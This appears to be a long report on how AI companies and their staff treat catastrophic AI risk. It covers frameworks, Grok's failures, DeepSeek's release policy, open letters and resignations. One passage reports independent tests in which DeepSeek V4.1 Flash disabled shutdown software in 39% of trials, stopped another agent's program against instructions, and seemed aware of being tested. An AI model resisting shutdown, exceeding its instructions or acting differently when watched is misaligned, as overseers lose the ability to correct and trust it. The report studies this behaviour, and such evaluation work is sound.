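On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge said he had used Anthropic's Claude to help prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Wang published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is arriving". He reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will soon automate it and become far better than people at improving AI models. He thought models now lack practical knowledge and technical infrastructure rather than intelligence.

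Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* reports that he accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He believed a good outcome was possible if the whole industry left its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

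Wang's view goes further than Zuckerberg's essay. Zuckerberg thinks distributing superintelligence widely would keep people in charge of it, but Wang doubts that people could control a sufficiently powerful system, and distributing more copies would not obviously help. The disagreement matters because Wang approves Meta's launches.

Some readers complained that Wang offered no proposals. The Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian jokingly asked him not to leave everyone in suspense. Wang replied the next day that he was proud of Meta's record, and cited the delay of Muse and the voluntary accord on superintelligence that Meta and its rivals signed in September. He also said Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers instead of to AI that improves itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence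 Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Meta would give up little by following Zuckerberg's advice, since it earns its money by serving customers. Outsiders could check the claim if Meta disclosed the share of its computing power that goes into automated AI research. Wang's earlier conduct is not encouraging. Soon after he joined Meta in 2025, he told staff in a memo that superintelligence was coming, and that to take it seriously they had to reorganise around research, products and infrastructure. In July of that year, Zuckerberg had written in a letter, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), that superintelligence was "now in sight". Both men responded by trying to build it faster. Wang may have changed his mind since then, and if so, his next decisions about launches should show it.

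### Musk's theory of what makes AI safe

Musk has said since 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he has put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10 to 20%. His private emails to OpenAI's founders suggest the fear was real. In 2023 he started xAI, which he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

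But he disagrees with most safety researchers about where the danger comes from. When he introduced xAI, he argued that an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would find humanity interesting and want to keep it around. He thinks the risk comes from teaching an AI to lie or to repeat approved opinions. Someone who believes this will see many chatbot filters as dangerous in themselves.

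Musk's theory has some merit, because a model that learns to deceive people about politics might learn to deceive them about other things. But curiosity is a poor guarantee of kindness, since scientists often harm the mice they study. Honesty doesn't prevent misuse either, since a truthful chatbot could give a terrorist correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The theory therefore leaves out much of what a safety team at another company would do.

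### Grok's safety documents

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, a week after Meta's first one. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and the company promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August.

In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model, on 9 July without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the launch with Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also criticised it. They worked for competitors, but those companies had been publishing safety reports. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had to take this on trust until xAI published a model card on 20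 August, six weeks after the launch. Google had also been late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but unlike xAI it had a safety framework in force.

xAI improved after that and published model cards for later versions of Grok. Norman Mu led a safety team there until the winter of 2025–26. In his farewell post he counted the first framework and the first model cards among the team's achievements, so some people inside the company clearly were doing this work.

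### The public failures of Grok

In February 2025 users found that someone had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer said a former OpenAI employee had made the change without permission (Fortune, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to publish them and to stop staff from changing them without review.

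On 8 July, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI launched Grok 4 the next day and apologised on 12 July for what it called horrific behaviour. Around the turn of the year, people used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, including some of real women and of minors, according to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*. xAI restricted the image tool in January after an international outcry.

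These failures are evidence about xAI's controls, though none came close to a catastrophe and a chatbot that insults people is a different problem from one that helps to build weapons. In February and again in May, one person could apparently change how Grok answered millions of users before anyone reviewed the change. If xAI can't prevent such changes to Grok's political opinions, it can't easily promise to prevent more dangerous ones. Publicly blaming one employee and his former employer is also the opposite of a just culture, in which a company first asks why its system let the change through.

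### What departing staff said

By February 2026, half of xAI's founders had left. Jimmy Ba, who led AI safety there, announced his departure on 10 February, a day after Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team. Publicly, both left on friendly terms. At least 11 engineers left around the same time.

Some of those who had left were blunter when they spoke anonymously to The Verge. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The same person said Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he saw safety as a form of censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Another called safety a "dead org". The Decoder also quotes the advice "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". These quotes come from very few people, and "zero" is an exaggeration if Mu's team wrote a framework and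 several model cards. But the remark about censorship fits what Musk says openly.

Musk said the departures happened because a growing company has to change its structure, and that he had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution". He answered the charge that xAI had no safety team by saying that safety was everyone's job and that he didn't want a powerless department that existed to reassure outsiders. OpenAI's Mark Chen has made a more moderate argument for bringing safety work into research. Integrating safety this way is reasonable if someone still has the authority to delay a launch. SpaceX is a somewhat worrying model for it. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries to SpaceX workers, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's belief that the company was on an urgent mission to build humanity a refuge in space. SpaceX has defended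 its safety record. If those employees were right, a sincere fear for humanity's future made ordinary precautions seem less important.

Devin Kim's account is kinder to Musk. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba, his supervisor, ignored Musk's directions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. He also says he had complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety made unlawful acts almost inevitable, including helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment, and no court has ruled on the claims.

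If Kim is right, it was the head of safety who held back safety work. His account is hard to reconcile with that of the anonymous former employees, who blamed Musk. Both could be partly true if Musk wanted tests for weapons and loss of control but disliked limits on what Grok could say or draw. Staff would then have received mixed signals about safety from Musk, and an ambitious manager could have followed whichever one helped ship the next model. The Center for AI Safety named Kim its president a week before he sued, although its executive director advises xAI, so at least one organisation that knew the company well took him seriously.

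### How far the leader's belief explains the conduct

Musk's warnings were a poor guide to how xAI would behave. Meta, whose leader plays down the danger, had a finished framework six months before xAI did, and by 2026 it had named the officials who must approve a launch. But the two companies differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence of how a leader's beliefs affect a company. Meta is almost twenty years older than xAI and had a large compliance department long before it had a frontier model, while xAI was a new company trying to catch up. Much of the evidence against xAI also dates from 2025, whereas the best evidence for Meta comes from after January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to publish frameworks and safety reports.

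Meta's own history is a fairer test, because Zuckerberg was in charge throughout. Between early 2025 and late 2026 the company added loss of control to its framework, published fuller safety reports and delayed a model. Zuckerberg did not express more worry during that time, so something else must explain most of the change. It could be the law, Wang's arrival, more capable models or the summer's accidents. Zuckerberg may also worry more in private than in print, and no lawsuit has yet made his files on the subject public.

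It is more useful to know what danger a leader sees in AI than how dangerous he thinks it is. Musk fears dishonest AI, and AI in the hands of people he distrusts. Zuckerberg fears that a few institutions will keep AI to themselves. Their worries are very different, but each man concludes that his own company should build superintelligence quickly, and neither worry gives a safety team much power to stop a launch.

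These two cases also cannot show how much a leader's fear adds to a given company's safety efforts. If Kim's account is accurate, xAI had directions on safety testing only because Musk was concerned, and Ba ignored them. The company might have done even less under an owner who had never worried about extinction.

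## Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

Lawsuits, leaked messages and former employees have revealed a lot about how OpenAI and xAI work. Outsiders have almost nothing comparable for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. They have to judge how seriously these companies take catastrophic risk from a few remarks by leaders and staff, the promises the companies have signed, and what the companies publish about their models, which until late 2026 included little about safety.

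These companies' decisions matter outside China because they release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI (2026), a US government body that evaluates AI models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls such systems a serious and growing threat to the United States. But this doesn't tell us much about the companies' safety culture, because careless developers can also build capable models.

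### What leaders and staff have said

Of the three developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) has said the most about safety. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in an internal letter that the company would concentrate on AGI research instead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, lists his four technical priorities: long-running tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and "extreme safety governance". He also named interpretability as a major direction for safety research.

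Three of Tang's four priorities would make AI systems less dependent on people, and the fourth is to keep those systems safe. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic similarly combined ambition and worry, so the letter makes Z.ai look more like those companies than like one that ignores the danger. It is unclear how many researchers or chips each priority will get.

There is less evidence about DeepSeek, and hardly any about Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of frontier AI and that the company had helped to set standards for them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff from DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the co-authors of an article in the journal Science, which argued that China's rules had created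 an "innovation- and openness-friendly institutional environment" and called for a single AI law. The article shows what some of their staff think of regulation, but not whether they worry about losing control of AI.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey on safety practices in late 2025, but Z.ai did. Axios reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer in 2026 either, nor did xAI or the French company Mistral.

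### The promises they signed

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024, though MiniMax and 01.ai have since joined. The signatories agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published the safety framework they promised, but eight of the twenty signatories worldwide had also failed to publish one.

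In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and fifteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic equivalent, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under a state-backed industry alliance. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the language very similar to that of the Seoul text. The companies promised to assess models before releasing them, to have testers attack them to find severe threats, and to be open about what the models can and can't do. A July 2025 revision added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

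The companies have mostly not shown whether they kept these promises. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The research firm SemiAnalysis later found published safety results for about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, as reported in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The SemiAnalysis figure probably exaggerates the problem, since 857 models must include many small models and minor variants that nobody would expect to be dangerous.

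### Z.ai's unpublished plan

In July 2025 Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. It told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not yet reached AGI. This is a poor reason, because outside criticism of such a plan is most useful before anyone has built AGI.

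By December 2025 Z.ai had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk. Perhaps its earlier plan was only a sketch, or it wanted a version it could publish. Z.ai does not seem to have published the new plan. In a paper published in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues still listed Z.ai among the companies without a public safety framework, and in a letter the following month Tang treated safety governance as a goal for future work.

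Z.ai has been more open about other people's findings than about its own intentions. The Future of Life Institute credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and with being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency.

### DeepSeek's releases, from V3.2 to V4.1

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, a year after it had promised to assess models before making them public. The system card did not mention any safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, though he conceded that the company might have tested the model without telling anyone. He also thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

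Hashim's argument was about later models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their systems were close to being able to help a novice develop a biological weapon. Because users can strip the protections from open weights, a developer of open models has to find any dangerous abilities before release. Hashim gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

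DeepSeek may well have run tests that it did not disclose. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing one source, that the company evaluated its models for frontier risks, including the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. If so, DeepSeek was testing for the right dangers, but outsiders could not learn how thorough the tests were or what the results were.

DeepSeek released the first V4 models in April 2026, again with open weights. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek's technical paper placed V4 three to six months behind the best models. According to an anonymous review, also called *DeepSeek V4* and published three days after the release, the paper did not discuss safety. So DeepSeek had published no more about dangerous abilities than it had with V3.2, although V4 was more powerful.

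In the autumn, more information came first from an outside group, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 tests of how V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. In one, the researchers warned the model that software was about to shut it down, and it disabled the software in 39% of trials. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model still did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one involving blackmail. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

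DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access, so the results are more credible but are not evidence of concern inside the company. A second assessment is better evidence of that. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the systemic risks of V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its report on 25 November. If "0813" means 13 August, the report came out more than three months after that version, too late to affect its release.

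### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy under which it might withhold some model weights. In an earlier statement on how it trains its models, it had written that "we publicly release all model weights".

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area separately, DeepSeek compares a new model with those that already exist:

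- At level L1 the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release the weights after the usual safety evaluation.
- At L2 it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. Staff must then analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines and add safeguards, and an ethics committee must approve the release.
- At L3 it matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and staff have recorded that margin internally.

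Before releasing any model's weights, DeepSeek staff must test the model without the filters that protect the company's website, because a downloaded copy won't have them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is the right test for an open model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek has also promised a model card with every release.

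One weakness of the levels is that they measure a model against other models instead of a fixed amount of danger. If DeepSeek's committee approves an L2 model, that model becomes the strongest one anyone can download. The next model, if slightly weaker in the same area, then counts as L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This makes some sense, since releasing weights adds little danger when equally capable ones are already available. But several companies doing the same could together raise the accepted level of danger, as NASA did with O-ring damage. And while DeepSeek stays a few months behind the frontier, many of its models may never reach L3.

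The red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and outsiders can't see the recorded margins. The committee has at least seven members, who come from management, product and operations as well as safety, legal and other teams, so some of the people who want a launch also vote on it. It is not clear whether Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, could overrule the committee. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company has not closed any model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises like these when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

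### Why Western measures may misjudge these companies

Most comparisons of AI companies give credit for public documents, such as a safety framework, test results or a whistleblowing policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba did very badly by that standard in 2025, and both received an F for their safety frameworks. Judging them this way could be unfair for two reasons.

The Chinese state makes some decisions that American companies make for themselves. Since August 2023, a developer whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people has had to register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. Officials, as well as company leaders, can therefore stop a launch in China, whereas in the United States that power belongs mostly to a chief executive or a board. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check for, and Chinese developers must also label AI-generated content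 and report incidents. State-linked bodies do some of the testing too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, broadly assesses the risks of frontier models.

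But the compulsory checks are mostly about content. A developer has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate and respects people's rights. A model that could help someone make a pathogen could still pass. Chinese officials know about such dangers. A February 2024 draft of the standard told developers to pay close attention to self-replication, malware and biological and chemical weapons. Since September 2025, the state's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework has recommended circuit breakers for extreme situations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the September 2026 version warns that the most powerful models may resist being shut down. But tests for catastrophic risk were still not compulsory when Zhang and colleagues recommended in 2026 that regulators require them. According to Actualno, the rules have also applied mainly to online services inside China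 and not to weights that a company posts on an international platform.

Silence is also weaker evidence that a Chinese developer is unconcerned because Chinese developers don't usually publish their internal rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that where rivals publish their safety tests, 20% of companies that worry about catastrophe stay silent, compared with 70% of those that don't. Silence then multiplies the odds that a company is unconcerned by 3.5. If hardly anyone publishes, and the figures are 80% and 95%, silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Publishing is stronger evidence of concern when nobody expects it, so DeepSeek deserves more credit for its policy than an American company that publishes one because California requires it.

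### Silence as a lack of concern

A sceptic can answer that DeepSeek is open about its methods. It says it publishes comprehensive technical reports for each model, and its rivals can study them in detail. A custom of keeping quiet therefore doesn't fully explain why it would describe how it trained a model but leave out whether it checked for weapons knowledge. The simplest explanation is that its staff were proud of the engineering and had little to report on safety. DeepSeek and Alibaba also promised in 2024 to be open about their models' limitations, and industry custom hardly excuses breaking that promise.

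This is a good argument, but a company could worry about the danger and still have reasons to hide its results. A finding that a model can help with cyberattacks might alarm Chinese regulators and support American calls for tighter export controls. Z.ai's unpublished plan and DeepSeek's reported tests fit this explanation as well as indifference. On V3.2 alone, the sceptic has the better case. By December 2026 it is harder to call DeepSeek unconcerned, though that doesn't mean it was concerned a year earlier.

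Dated test records would settle most of the disagreement. If DeepSeek tested V3.2 for dangerous abilities before release, it could show the results to an outside assessor without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Records that begin only in autumn 2026 would support the sceptic.

It also helps to watch how the companies behave where Chinese law requires little of them. If Alibaba tests the weights it posts abroad as carefully as the chatbot it registers at home, compliance can't be its only motive. Actualno reports that Alibaba and the technology group Tencent have recently released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. Unless officials privately told them to, this looks like concern about risk, since it makes the models less useful to some customers.

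The first real test of DeepSeek's policy will come when a model reaches L2 or L3. It would be good evidence of concern if the company then released the weights with a model card giving results for all four risks, and much better evidence if it withheld the weights while a rival released a comparable model and took its users. If DeepSeek published a card without safety results, it would keep its promise to publish one, but outsiders would learn no more about dangerous abilities than they did from the V3.2 card.

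How these companies treat employees who object may be the hardest thing to learn. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged all three to set up and publish whistleblowing policies. Outsiders can't tell whether staff are content, afraid or not worried until someone describes raising a concern at one of the companies and what happened next.

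## What employees said across companies in 2026

In 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies signed letters, resigned publicly, posted their own estimates of the chance of human extinction, and talked to reporters, often anonymously. Some of the people who build the most capable models are plainly frightened, but it is harder to tell how many, because those who spoke were not a random sample. There is much less evidence from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and outsiders can hardly tell what their staff think about catastrophic risk.

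### From thirteen signatures to 1,386

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They wrote that the risks of AI included human extinction, and that confidentiality agreements stopped the people who knew most about the risks from discussing them. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

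By the summer of 2026, employees needed much less courage to sign a public statement. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said the world might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

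The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) put it, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter also doesn't mention extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported it, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) that these omissions were deliberate and clever, because people could sign without sharing any particular view of the danger. The word "pacing" was also a way to avoid "pause". Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, with coining this use of the word.

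The letter's signatories disagree about a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

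Signing was also fairly safe, at least at two of the companies. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee risks little by signing a letter that their employer helped to write, so the signature is weak evidence of how much that person would sacrifice for safety.

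The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and some of the people who judge whether a model is safe to release, such as Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Their signatures suggest that senior people at these companies, as well as junior staff and outsiders, worry that the world may need a way to slow down.

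### What share of each company signed

The letter eventually had 1,386 signatures, according to Infobae. On the evening of its release, Andrew Trask, founder of the non-profit OpenMined, counted the signatories from three companies and divided each count by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. thezvi reprinted his figures.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
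|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's total later rose to 394, according to Korbak and colleagues. Dividing 394 by 10,473 gives 3.8%, or about one employee in 27.

LinkedIn headcounts are rough because they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees at the end of September, fewer than LinkedIn showed in July, so the share of its employees who signed was probably a little above 10%. The Google figure is the least reliable because Trask seems to have divided signatories from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone, which would make DeepMind's share look too high. A similar calculation for Meta would be meaningless because most of its employees are not involved in building AI models. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing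 from the list.

More accurate headcounts wouldn't change the shares much. If OpenAI had 8,000 employees, still only 4.9% of them would have signed. A bigger problem is that nobody knows why the other 96% didn't sign. Some surely disagreed with the letter. Others may have thought it too weak, disliked asking the government for help, or never heard about it. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. Many employees also work in sales, law or finance, and may have no firm opinion about automated AI research. If only 3,000 of OpenAI's staff worked on research, to use an invented number, and all 394 signatories were among them, 13% of the research staff would have signed.

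The 3.8% is a minimum for the share of OpenAI's staff who were willing to ask for these tools in public. The share who fear a catastrophe could be lower, because someone like Sawyer could sign without being very afraid, or higher, because many frightened people may not have signed.

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter within days demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Comparing that with the July 2026 letter is a bit unfair, since the company was much smaller in 2023 and its staff stood to lose a lucrative share sale. But the comparison suggests that few OpenAI employees felt it was urgent to sign in 2026, even with the company's approval.

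Google employees do sign petitions, despite the company's low share. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a letter urging both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic had done. When Engadget reported on it, almost 400 of its roughly 450 signatories worked at Google, about twice as many Google employees as Trask found on the July letter. They were also asking their own employer to turn down a powerful customer, which is riskier than asking the government for research. Google's staff may care more about military uses of AI than about losing control of it, or the February organisers may have had better contacts there.

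The share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which made it easier for his staff to sign. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in how worried the two workforces are, but it needn't mean that working at Anthropic makes people more worried. Worried people also move from OpenAI to Anthropic, which raises Anthropic's share and lowers OpenAI's even if nobody changes their mind.

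### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. He stayed at Anthropic for four months. Over three years at the two companies, he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model.

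On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He urged other researchers to reconsider their work, or at least to use the moment to call for different conditions. His post had more than 115 million views by the next evening.

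Coxon wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to CTech. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race", believing they had to win because no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, understanding the danger is not enough to make a company slow down.

Coxon's account was a criticism of Anthropic's strategy more than a report of misconduct. In an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it might, because people under pressure to race have to "cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pressing on.

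The timing of his resignation was unusual. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that, so he got none. His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's listing. He didn't disclose what they would have been worth. Mills points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

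Coxon gave up money by not waiting until November, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited and had the money too. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, so he could better afford the loss than a colleague with no other savings. But those shares also gave him a reason not to accuse OpenAI of recklessness just as it was preparing to go public.

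Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but his colleagues' replies are better evidence of what other people believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

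Posting in a personal capacity, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction, and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would win. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who had kept their jobs publicly agreed.

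Hubinger's estimate is a little less dramatic than Coxon's claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, which Hubinger did not claim, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Both statements can be true, because "could" covers a 4% chance as well as a 40% one. An airline passenger would refuse to board at either level of risk, but 40% would justify more alarm than 4% among the people developing AI.

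Critics say that such warnings are advertising, because they make the product sound powerful and encourage rules that only rich companies could follow. The theory fits some of what employees say, such as Coxon's prediction of systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight." But it is hard to see how Anthropic benefits when its head of alignment science announces, weeks before a share sale, that the company has no plan for controlling what it hopes to build. Coxon had also given up his stake, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

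### What they told each other

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are.

Some internal messages support Coxon. After he resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying" and "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. The New York Times published the messages in a report, republished by The Irish Times, for which it spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The messages are hard to explain as marketing because the employees were writing to colleagues rather than to investors or regulators. But people who join a group chat about AI risk are likely to be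 worried about it, and "we've all" may refer only to the chat's members.

The evidence about executives is weaker. Coxon named none of the people he had heard, and no private messages from executives have become public to confirm his account. Marks's remark about seniority is consistent with it, and Marks is well placed to know, at least about Anthropic.

Employees had started organising well before September. After the Hugging Face attack, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly, according to nine of the newspaper's sources. They talked on office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. By September some were urging their own executives to pause, and a few joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the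 Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She wanted people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

Such a group could have more power than individual employees, because a company can replace one researcher who threatens to quit over a launch but probably not fifty who work on the same model. OpenAI's staff showed this power in 2023, although they used it against the board. It is too early to say whether the coalition has enough members in important jobs to delay anything.

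Others spoke under their own names that week. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Connor Leahy, who campaigns for regulation at the non-profit ControlAI, described "a bit of a dam break" after years in which people were scared of seeming too alarmist. If Leahy is right, much of the apparent rise in fear during 2026 was fear people already had but now felt free to express. Some of it was surely new, since the attack on Hugging Face gave them something concrete to fear.

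Hubinger, Marks and Steele all work on safety. They know the subject best, but they chose it because it worried them. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his views are harder to predict. Accounts from a few more people like him would be more informative than accounts from many more safety researchers.

### The claim that executives have lost touch

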